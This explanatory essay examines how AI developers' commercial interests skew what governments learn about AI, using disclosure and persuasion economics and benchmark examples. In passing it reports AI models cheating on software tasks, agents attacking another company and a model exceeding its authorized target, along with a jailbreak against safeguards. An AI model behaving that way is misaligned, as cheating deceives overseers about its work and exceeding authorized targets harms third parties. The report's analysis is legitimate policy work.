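# How commercial incentives shape what governments learn about AI, and how that can speed up an arms race

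## What governments need to know about AI, and who can tell them

Governments decide which AI research to fund, which models to restrict, which chips may leave the country and what software their armed forces will use. The officials, legislators and military leaders who make these decisions learn most of the relevant facts from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose AI models are among the most capable yet built. These companies make money from the models they describe. Much of what they know is also private information, which in economics means information that one party to a decision has and another lacks. When officials believe that their country is racing a foreign rival, errors in what the companies tell them can change how fast both countries go.

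### The shutdown of Fable 5

In June 2026 a warning from Amazon led the US government, within about a day, to force Anthropic's best model off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of it with fewer safeguards that only a small group of cyber-defence partners could use. Two days later Amazon, a partner of Anthropic and a major investor in it, told senior officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By the next evening the Commerce Department had put both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models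 off for all its customers.

Officials already knew the model, having worked with Anthropic to test its safeguards before launch, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The statement also said that the government had since given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with its contents. Fortune (2026) reported that administration officials disagreed and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One of them blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump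 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The government had some means of finding out for itself. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government had run its own tests, though it is unclear whether it ran them before the letter went out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency later judged Anthropic's first repairs inadequate. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers now agree the safeguards are extraordinarily strong, though this is the company's account of their opinion.

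None of this proves bad faith. Amazon stood to lose from damage to a company it partly owns, and said only that governments often ask a leading cloud provider about security risks. Anthropic could lose customers, and it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock-market listing that same month, as Parekh (2026) recalls in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. The officials had to decide quickly whether to believe an investor or a seller, apparently with little information of their own to check either account.

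### What officials need to know, and who knows it first

Most basically, governments need to know what current models can do. The developer knows first, because it tests a model before releasing it. That advantage shrinks fast after release, when customers, cloud partners, competitors and independent evaluators (bodies that neither sell the model nor depend on its sale) can test it too. For example, when METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other publicly available model METR had tested with the same set-up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

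Developers decide what outsiders see of unreleased models. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that asks companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Thirty days is short notice if a company has already used the model internally for months. Anthropic has since promised designated government partners earlier access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Presumably Anthropic would judge, at least at first, which of its models qualify.

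Knowledge of what has gone wrong is more scattered. If a model misbehaves inside the laboratory, only the developer sees it. If a customer misuses a model, the developer has the logs. Anthropic, for example, keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks. The victim of an attack may know about the damage before the developer does, without knowing that a model was involved. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that one of the Commerce Department's conditions for lifting the controls was that Anthropic report malicious activity to the government. This suggests that officials were not already confident of getting that information.

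Officials also want to know how fast AI is progressing. To find out, they would need, among other things, training results that no developer has published and figures on how much computing power developers have ordered. Some of the best recent evidence on orders became public because Anthropic wanted to sell shares. Its amended prospectus listed commitments of about $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Such commitments are better evidence of what a company expects to need than of what the resulting models will be able to do.

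Governments also need to know the capability gap, which is how far one country's best models trail another's, usually stated in months. Chinese developers have the facts about their models before any American company does. Everyone else relies on the models those developers release and on whatever intelligence services can learn about the rest. American developers still have an advantage over US officials because they can compare a Chinese model with their own unreleased ones, but they tend to make these comparisons for a purpose. Anthropic found that several models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the exploit from Amazon's report, and it offered this as evidence that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. The finding covers a single demonstration, so an official who took it as a general measure of Chinese progress would be reading far too much into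 it.

### A commercial race and an arms race

An AI race is a competition between firms or states to reach more capable AI first, whether or not the use is military. An arms race is a narrower competition in which states build up military strength in response to each other. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference affects what officials should do.

A firm that falls behind loses customers and may shut down or sell itself to a competitor, and its owners bear most of the loss. It can also buy its competitor's product and test it, so it can quickly correct a mistaken idea of the competitor's strength. A state that falls behind in an arms race fears coercion or defeat and has no comparable way out. Because the other side hides its weapons, the state has to respond to its own estimate of them. If the estimate is too high, the state builds more than it needs, and the other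 side then has a real build-up to respond to.

In *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, a February 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders use "arms race" much more loosely, for any contest in which adversaries keep expanding their use of a common technology to gain an edge. Their examples include contests between authors and journals, and between citizens and the agencies that read their comments. They argue that the large AI companies "profit from the race dynamic itself", whichever side is ahead. This claim about suppliers is also useful for thinking about races between states, though the companies' accounts complicate it.

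Commercial competition and the race between governments can intensify each other. Competition for customers produces models with military uses. Anthropic, for example, describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Once a company sells such a model, governments have reason to treat the company's release schedule as a matter of national security. In turn, officials who accept the race narrative, the public claim that the United States and China are in an AI race that one of them must win, have a reason to fund companies and be lenient with them.

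In the Fable 5 case, fear of foreign rivals may have helped both to take the model down and to bring it back. The Next Web repeated an anonymously sourced report that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak. It also noted that several outlets attributed the reversal partly to worries that foreign rivals would gain ground while a leading American model was unavailable. Neither account has official confirmation.

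### Who gains from which belief

The table below shows what commercial interest American firms have in officials holding each of four beliefs. Developers of closed models let customers use a model without downloading it, while developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The entries are inferences from how each group makes money, not a record of what any company has told officials.

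| | AI is very capable | AI is very dangerous | China is close | China is far behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers of closed models** | Government sales, higher valuations, priority for power and chips | Rules that smaller or open-weight competitors cannot meet, at the risk of limits on their own models | Public money, light regulation, faster permits | Customers' and investors' confidence in their lead |
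| **Developers of open-weight models** | Users who want a strong model on their own machines | Almost nothing, since nobody can recall a downloaded model | Support for American open models as an alternative to Chinese ones | Little, since open release then looks like a gift to a rival |
| **Chipmakers** | Larger orders and support for new data centres | Little, apart from some demand for secure hardware | Subsidies at home, and the argument that export controls have failed | The argument that sales to China carry little risk |
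| **Defence contractors** | Budgets for AI in weapons and planning | Contracts to defend against AI-enabled attacks | Bigger budgets and quicker purchasing | Little, apart from work on keeping the lead |
| **Investors** | Higher prices for their holdings | Protection from new entrants for firms they already own | Public money and light rules for those firms | Less fear of cheap foreign competition |

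A chipmaker that wants to sell to China can use either belief about China. A developer of closed models benefits from a reputation for building dangerous models until officials act on it. In June an administration official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because they had not reached the level set by Mythos. Anthropic's claim to have the most capable cyber model was good marketing, but it also helped explain why the controls applied only to Anthropic.

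The rows overlap. When Anthropic went public in November, Alphabet, Microsoft and four companies that design or make chips (AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC) bought $26 billion of its shares privately, The Tech Portal reports. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Google also builds competing models and designs its own AI chips, so it belongs in at least three rows.

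Commercial bias therefore has no single direction, so officials can't correct for it by discounting everything companies tell them by a fixed amount. They have to ask who is speaking, what decision is pending, and what else the speaker owns. An interested party may still be telling the truth, and whether officials can believe it depends a good deal on what they are able to check.

The same company may also stress different things to different listeners. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic existential risks to humanity", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the company, read the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal business. Both can be right, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to list every risk and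 commercial reasons to describe them drily. Mowshowitz also took from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals without AI that improves itself. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and to resist business and political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. These positions are compatible, since a company can hold back an unsafe model without trying to slow the whole field. But a legislator who heard only Amodei's promise would get a different picture of the company from an investor who read the prospectus.

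### The money at stake

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The net loss for the same period was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Kahawatungu. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, with an operating loss of $567 million. Auditors normally check only the full-year accounts in an American prospectus, so it is safest to treat the half-year and quarterly figures as unaudited.

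Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion based on shares outstanding, or $1.5 trillion including employees' options and similar claims. The $81.3 billion listing was the largest on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day, 19 November, at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Based on the smaller valuation, that rise added roughly $190 billion to the company's value, more than five times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. When prices are this sensitive to expectations, a change in what officials and investors believe about AI can be worth far more to a developer than a year of sales.

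OpenAI is still private, and all its current figures are unaudited. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Schneier and Sanders say the industry's giants are profiting from the race, but with losses larger than its revenue, OpenAI hardly is yet. Its shareholders are betting that it will. They valued it at $852 billion in March and at $1.25 trillion in the autumn round, for which OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Reports differ on how much the round has raised so far. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Completes $11 Billion Portion Of Funding At $1.25 Trillion Value* gives roughly $11 billion, citing people familiar with the deal, while Interfax-Ukraine relays a CNBC figure of $15 billion.

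OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that the moment was "ill-advised" for a listing. The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until it publishes a prospectus, outsiders depend on partial figures that can give quite different impressions. Third-quarter revenue rose by about 50 per cent on the previous quarter, while annualized revenue grew by 70 per cent over the same period, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. Companies usually calculate annualized revenue by multiplying their latest month's revenue by twelve.

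## When an interested party can be believed

When a company publishes some of its figures and holds back the rest, a wary investor assumes the missing ones are bad. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under the right conditions, this suspicion is enough to make the company reveal everything relevant that it knows. This result, which economists call unravelling, is the best theoretical argument for relying on voluntary disclosure, the release of checkable information by a party free to stay silent. But the conditions will rarely all hold when a government deals with frontier developers.

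### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can say nothing, or something vague, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. A seller with any apples could charge more by disclosing them, so buyers take silence to mean that the box is empty. By the same reasoning, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven, so the seller gains nothing by being vague. Grossman was mainly interested in a monopolist with a new product, which is close to the position of a developer with an unreleased model.

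Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) generalized the argument with a model he called a persuasion game. An interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, holds several pieces of data and chooses which to show a decision-maker. He can conceal data but cannot misreport them. Milgrom proved that the interested party ends up revealing everything that matters to the decision. A salesman, for example, could always show his data, so he hides them only if hiding leaves buyers at least as optimistic as the data would. Buyers' estimates are therefore never too low, and because rational buyers are right on average, their estimates are never too high either.

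To apply this result to a government and an AI developer, one has to assume that:

- officials can check what the developer shows them, and the developer cannot get away with lying
- publishing costs the developer nothing, apart from the effect of the news itself
- officials know that the developer has the evidence
- officials know which way the developer wants to push them
- officials can take in all the evidence, and they think the worst of whatever is missing

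AI companies' claims are already harder to check than those of Grossman's sellers, whose buyers can open the box. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary access to the models were generally not enough to confirm that the model a company had tested was the one its customers were using.

It is also hard to know whether a developer wants its model to seem more capable or less. A company that withholds the results of a hacking test might be hiding a weak model from customers or a dangerous one from regulators. Officials who can't tell which have no obvious worst case to assume about the missing results.

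Voluntary disclosure is incomplete even in markets where products are easier to evaluate than AI. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites research on nutrition labels. When labels were voluntary, makers of healthier foods tended to use them and makers of less healthy foods often did not. Mandatory labels then changed what people bought, so shoppers had probably not already inferred that unlabeled foods tended to be less healthy.

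Grossman had a second answer for cases where quality is too hard to check. If buyers can see whether the product breaks down, the seller can offer a warranty, and buyers will distrust anyone who offers less than a full one. A developer could, in principle, vouch for a model by promising to pay for the harm it causes. But Grossman's main argument assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of a breakdown, whereas the harm from an AI model depends a good deal on who uses it and for what. The worst accidents might also cost more than the company is worth, in which case it couldn't pay in full. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) also assumes that a company knows more than its regulator. It proposes mechanisms built on "testing by betting", a branch of statistics that measures the evidence against a claim by how much a gambler would win by betting against it.

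### When disclosure costs something

Suppose that officials can check everything and know that the developer has tested its model, but that publishing the result is costly for the developer. Robert Verrecchia analysed this problem for company accounts in 1983. In his model, as Zhu presents it in a set of slides, disclosure lowers the firm's value by a fixed "proprietary cost", for example because competitors learn something useful. The manager publishes news that is better than a certain threshold and withholds the rest.

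A simplified version shows how many results can stay hidden when publishing has a small cost. Suppose a safety result is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (very unsafe) to 1 (very safe), and the developer wants officials' estimate of it to be as high as possible. For the developer, the cost of publishing is equivalent to lowering that estimate by 0.1. If developers hide every result below some threshold t, the hidden results average t/2, so officials assume t/2 when a developer publishes nothing. A developer whose result is exactly t is indifferent between publishing and hiding it when t − 0.1 = t/2, which gives t = 0.2, so the worst fifth of results stay hidden. If the cost doubles, so does the threshold, and at a cost of 0.5 nobody publishes anything.

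Officials' estimates in this example are right on average. They know that a silent developer's result is below 0.2, but they can't tell 0.19 from 0.01, which may be the distinction they most need when a model is dangerous.

Disclosure can harm AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists legitimate reasons for keeping training data private, including intellectual property and the security of the model. Vendors who sell AI to public bodies also worry because anyone can request documents that a government holds. One vendor in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) said "Everything's FOIAed", referring to American freedom-of-information law. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that companies may have strong reasons to hide risks unless they have some legal protection for reporting them.

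These costs are higher for bad news than for good news. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* observes that capability results help a company sell its models, while risk results can increase its liability and the likelihood of lawsuits. In the example, publishing a capability result would have a negative cost. Officials will therefore probably hear more about what models can do than about what might go wrong, even if every published number is true. The index found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before releasing a model and reported the results at release.

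Technology may reduce some of the risks of disclosure. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models a seller who must reveal a secret before a buyer will agree to a deal, but who fears the buyer will take it without paying. The paper proposes that AI agents on secure hardware examine the secret and release it only if both sides agree. A developer and a government tester could perhaps use something similar, though it would not address the developer's fear of lawsuits.

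### When officials don't know whether the evidence exists

The nine companies that the transparency index did not credit with testing and reporting may have had bad results or none, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not help competitors. One answer is that investors are never sure the manager has a forecast to release, so a manager who withholds a bad one can be taken for a manager who has none.

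In the safety test example, the result, x, is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, but publication is now free and there is only a probability q that the developer has run the test. A developer that has not run the test cannot prove that it has no result, and one that has run it hides any result below a cut-off t.

Officials who hear nothing have to average over two possibilities. With probability 1 − q the developer has not tested, and their best guess is 0.5. With probability q·t it has a result below t, and such results average t/2. A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and hiding, so officials' estimate after silence must also be t:

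t = [(1 − q)/2 + q·t²/2] / [(1 − q) + q·t]

Multiplying out gives q·t²/2 + (1 − q)·t − (1 − q)/2 = 0. The table shows the solution for four values of q.

| Chance that the developer has tested (q) | Results it would hide | Chance that it has a result and hides it | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | Below 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
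| 90% | Below 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

The more certain officials are that the developer has tested, the less it can hide. When q is 50%, the developer can hide a result of 0.4, which is not far below average. When q is 90%, it would disclose that result. At 100%, the cut-off falls to zero and the developer discloses every result, as in Grossman's model.

However, concealment rises at first as testing spreads, because more developers have something to hide. The chance that a given developer is hiding a result peaks at 25%, when q is 75%, and then falls. A government that pushed developers to test more, without finding out who had tested, might not reduce concealment for quite a while.

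The uncertainty also hurts honest developers. When q is 50%, officials assign 0.41 to every silent developer, which is correct on average but wrong for almost every individual company. Developers that never tested would average 0.5, and those with something to hide average about 0.21.

This suggests that officials should try to establish which tests a developer has run before they see any results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks whether a developer tested earlier versions of a model without reporting those tests, and also asks about cryptographic commitments. For example, a developer could publish a hash of its test plan, a short code calculated from the document that conceals the contents but lets anyone confirm later that the plan has not changed. That moves q close to 100% for the registered tests, but it can't reveal tests that the developer never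 registered.

A company that says it has no evidence is sometimes telling the truth. Some of the vendors in *Disclosure or Marketing?* described themselves as integrators, who assemble products from other companies' models and can't see inside all the parts. The worked case also treats q as fixed, but a real developer decides whether to test. If lawyers warn that a documented risk is worse in court than an unexamined one, the developer may prefer not to test.

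A determined developer can also hide bad results behind good ones. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the seller's facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. This assumption is sound if the buyer knows how many facts there were. Similarly, an official who sees five high test scores learns little without knowing how many tests the developer ran. If scores vary at random between 0 and 1, the fifth-best out of ten will average about 0.55, and the fifth-best out of 50 about 0.90.

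Companies can use the same trick on rankings. On AI "arenas", websites that rank models by users' preferences, a company can enter several near-copies of one model and hope that one ranks high by luck. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes a ranking method that reduces the incentive to do this.

### Claims that nobody can check

Much of what companies tell officials is cheap talk rather than evidence, meaning that the speaker can say it at no expense and the listener cannot check it. An example is an executive saying in a private meeting that a Chinese laboratory is catching up. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such talk can still carry information, but only in coarse form. The speaker in effect divides the possibilities into ranges and reports which range the truth lies in.

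For example, suppose the rival's position runs from 0 (far behind) to 1 (level), with every value equally likely. Officials want spending to equal that position, so they would spend 0.6 if the rival were at 0.6. The executive's company sells to the government and always wants spending to be 0.1 higher. Both sides dislike spending above their target as much as spending below it. If officials believed exact figures, the executive would add 0.1 to each one. Officials know this, so they can't trust an exact figure from the executive.

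But officials can believe the executive if he chooses between two vague messages, "far behind" for anything below 0.3 and "close" for anything above it. They respond by setting spending at the midpoint of the range he reports, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the true value is exactly 0.3, he would like spending of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 he prefers the lower amount and above it the higher one, so he has no reason to misreport.

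If the bias is only 0.05, three distinct messages are possible, with divisions at about 0.13 and 0.47. Once it reaches 0.25, officials learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel found that the listener generally does better as the two sides' interests become more similar. (Kono and Kandori's (2021) *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* corrects mistakes in the proof that these ranges exist, but finds none in the theorem.) According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when interests coincide, while directly opposed interests allow only "babbling", which tells the listener nothing.

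In the example, "far behind" covers 30% of the possibilities and "close" covers 70%. When the speaker gains from alarm, the alarming message is vaguer, so an official who hears that a rival is "close" should rule out only the possibilities in which the rival is furthest behind.

Real statements usually fall between checkable evidence and cheap talk, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes as two ends of a continuum. A false figure in a share prospectus can bring a lawsuit. A gloomy guess about a foreign laboratory, offered over the phone, carries little risk because it would be hard to show that the speaker didn't believe it.

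### Choosing the test

A company can also persuade officials without hiding or exaggerating anything, by choosing what to measure. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, and the judge sees both the method and the result.

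The same numbers can be applied to an AI programme. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a foreign rival is close, and will fund a programme if that chance reaches 50%. Without new evidence, they won't fund it. A perfectly accurate study would have a 30% chance of showing that the rival is close, so there would be a 30% chance that they fund the programme.

The company that would run the programme can do better by commissioning a study that always reports "close" when the rival is close, and also reports "close" in three-sevenths of the cases where the rival is not. The study might, for instance, compare the two countries only on public benchmarks where the rival does unusually well. It reports "close" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of those reports are right, so officials who read one put the chance that the rival is close at exactly 50%, which is enough for them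 to fund the programme. They therefore fund it 60% of the time, although the rival is close only 30% of the time.

Nobody has lied, and officials have drawn the correct conclusion from the study. No study could do better for the company, because officials' beliefs must still average 30% across its possible results, so they can reach 50% at most 60% of the time. But the study hasn't made officials' decisions any more accurate. If they had ignored it and never funded the programme, they would have been right 70% of the time. With it, they are still right 70% of the time, because they correctly fund the programme 30% of the time and correctly refuse 40% of the time.

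The company needs to know what the official already believes, though. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study decision-makers who start from different beliefs. An official who started at 20% would reach only about 37% after the same "close" report, and would still refuse.

The calculation also assumes that the company publishes whatever the study finds. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* instead supposes that the sender may be able to dictate the report, and that the reader can't tell when this has happened. In the funding example, a company with that power would always dictate "close". If officials think there is less than a three-sevenths chance (about 43%) that the company has this power, it can compensate by making the honest version of the study stricter, and still get its money 60% of the time. Above that threshold, officials stop believing the study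 and never fund the programme.

A company therefore has a selfish reason to want evaluators whom officials mostly trust, but not to make them fully independent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the safety commitments of 12 AI companies and found that none had promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. The policies alone don't let officials rule out interference, though they also don't show that any company has interfered.

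Governments could prevent much of this by choosing the tests themselves, as they often do in other industries. For example, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that drug factories must admit inspectors and that tax authorities can demand a firm's records. The paper argues that governments don't yet know whether or how to regulate AI, so it is hard to say what information they are entitled to. It also warns that AI firms might manipulate what they share, much as financial firms tend to game stress tests.

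### Setting interested parties against each other

Officials who can't design their own tests may still get good information from companies with opposing interests. Milgrom and John Roberts argued in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that if, for every wrong decision, somebody with the relevant evidence would prefer the right one, that party will present the evidence. Officials can then reach the right decision by listening to everyone, without having to be clever or suspicious.

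The funding example shows why this helps. After the favourable study, officials are at exactly 50%. A competitor that would lose from the programme therefore has reason to commission any honest second study with some chance of bringing them below 50%, so the first company's carefully chosen test no longer settles the decision.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) gives another reason to use advocates even when a neutral investigator is available. It considers investigators whose pay depends on the decision. If one person looks for evidence on both sides and finds some of each, the evidence may cancel out, leaving the decision unchanged and the effort unrewarded. Two advocates, each arguing one side, have a stronger incentive to keep looking. An agency that can reward careful work directly has less need for advocates.

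Competition works less well when evidence is expensive to disclose. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that each party may then disclose less because it expects others to disclose. Each believes that more evidence will, on average, move officials toward its own view, so it is tempted to leave the expense to others. As a result, officials can learn less from two informants than from one.

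Governments also need time to hear the reply before they act. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic had a strong interest in answering Amazon's report, but it published its evidence only after the government had acted.

The most serious failure occurs when all the informed parties want the same thing. Five companies that would each profit from the programme could commission five studies, and none would have a reason to look for evidence against it. Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*, prove that strategic disclosure by competing candidates reduces the value that the person choosing between them gets by at most a constant factor, but only if the candidates' qualities are independent. The result might apply to an agency choosing between several developers' models, but it doesn't cover several developers describing the same foreign rival.

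On this reasoning, officials should expect better information from American companies about how dangerous AI is than about how close China is. Developers of closed and open-weight models want different safety rules, so each group has reason to dispute the other's evidence of danger. But most of the industry, apart from some chipmakers, has no similar reason to dispute a claim that China is close. Taxpayers would gain from learning that a costly programme was unnecessary, but they have no evidence of their own. Chinese developers have evidence, but American officials would have little reason to believe them.

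Officials can make some use of a single company's conflicting interests. If a developer has to publicly tell officials that China is close and shareholders that its own lead is wide, each audience can challenge it with what it told the other. In a private briefing, it can tell officials whatever supports its request.

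## How developers test and describe their own models

Testing an AI model gives its developer many chances to choose the test that suits it. Between finishing a model and publishing a score for it, the developer decides:

- which benchmarks to use (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule)
- which version of the model to enter, since it usually has several candidates shortly before release
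- what settings and surrounding software to use, which determine how long the model can think, what tools it has and what it remembers
- how many attempts to allow
- what counts as success, for instance when a model gets the answer by breaking the rules
- which results to publish, and which competitors to show beside them

Testing a model requires choices, and most of the options are defensible. But the developer has a stake in the result and can often see some scores before it decides.

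In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished maths problems on which other models managed less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, tested the version of o3 available to customers, which scored about 10%. The higher score was probably an upper bound from a version with more computing power, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* explains. At the launch OpenAI had mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 used a lot of computing power while answering. An official would have needed some technical knowledge to see from that phrase that customers might get a weaker model.

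### Tests that developers choose, write or pay for

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It chose 18 benchmarks for the model's system card (the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks), and Mythos led on 17 of them. On the other, R&D World reports, Mythos scored 92.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 92.6 and 93.6.

Developers also write their own tests. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. The comparison is fair only if Astra also ran without those safeguards. A developer that writes a test for a known failure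 may also train its next model to avoid it, so a perfect score could be weak evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations.

OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems in FrontierMath, a math benchmark that seemed independent because an outside institute, Epoch AI, had created it. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained the arrangement in January 2025. OpenAI could also see the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was holding back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention the company. OpenAI's promise not to train on the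 problems was only verbal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch AI's later tests give some idea of whether this access helped. If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they should do better on the problems it could see than on the others. The table uses results from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

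| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs combined | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, the models did better on the problems OpenAI could not see than on those it could. Epoch found that neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant, and the two sets may not be equally hard. This is still fair evidence that the models had not memorized the answers, though it can't rule out a subtler advantage. If OpenAI learned from the problems what kind of mathematics to train for, its models would improve on both sets.

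The answer key was also unreliable. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven. Earlier scores were therefore based partly on faulty problems, whoever measured them.

### Entering many versions and keeping the best

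On the ranking website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users vote between two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt, and a model's score depends on these votes and the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. In a sample taken between January and March 2025, the researchers found that some companies were privately testing many versions of a model before release. Meta was testing 27 shortly before it launched Llama 4 and Google was testing 10, while no academic laboratory was testing any.

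To see what a company might gain from this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, the AI company where many of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. It estimated that a company testing 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink as new users voted. Arena objected, too, that the researchers' simulations assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. The simulations are also hard to rely on because the paper puts the gain from testing 10 versions at about 100 points in one passage, but the gain from testing 20 at about 50 in another.

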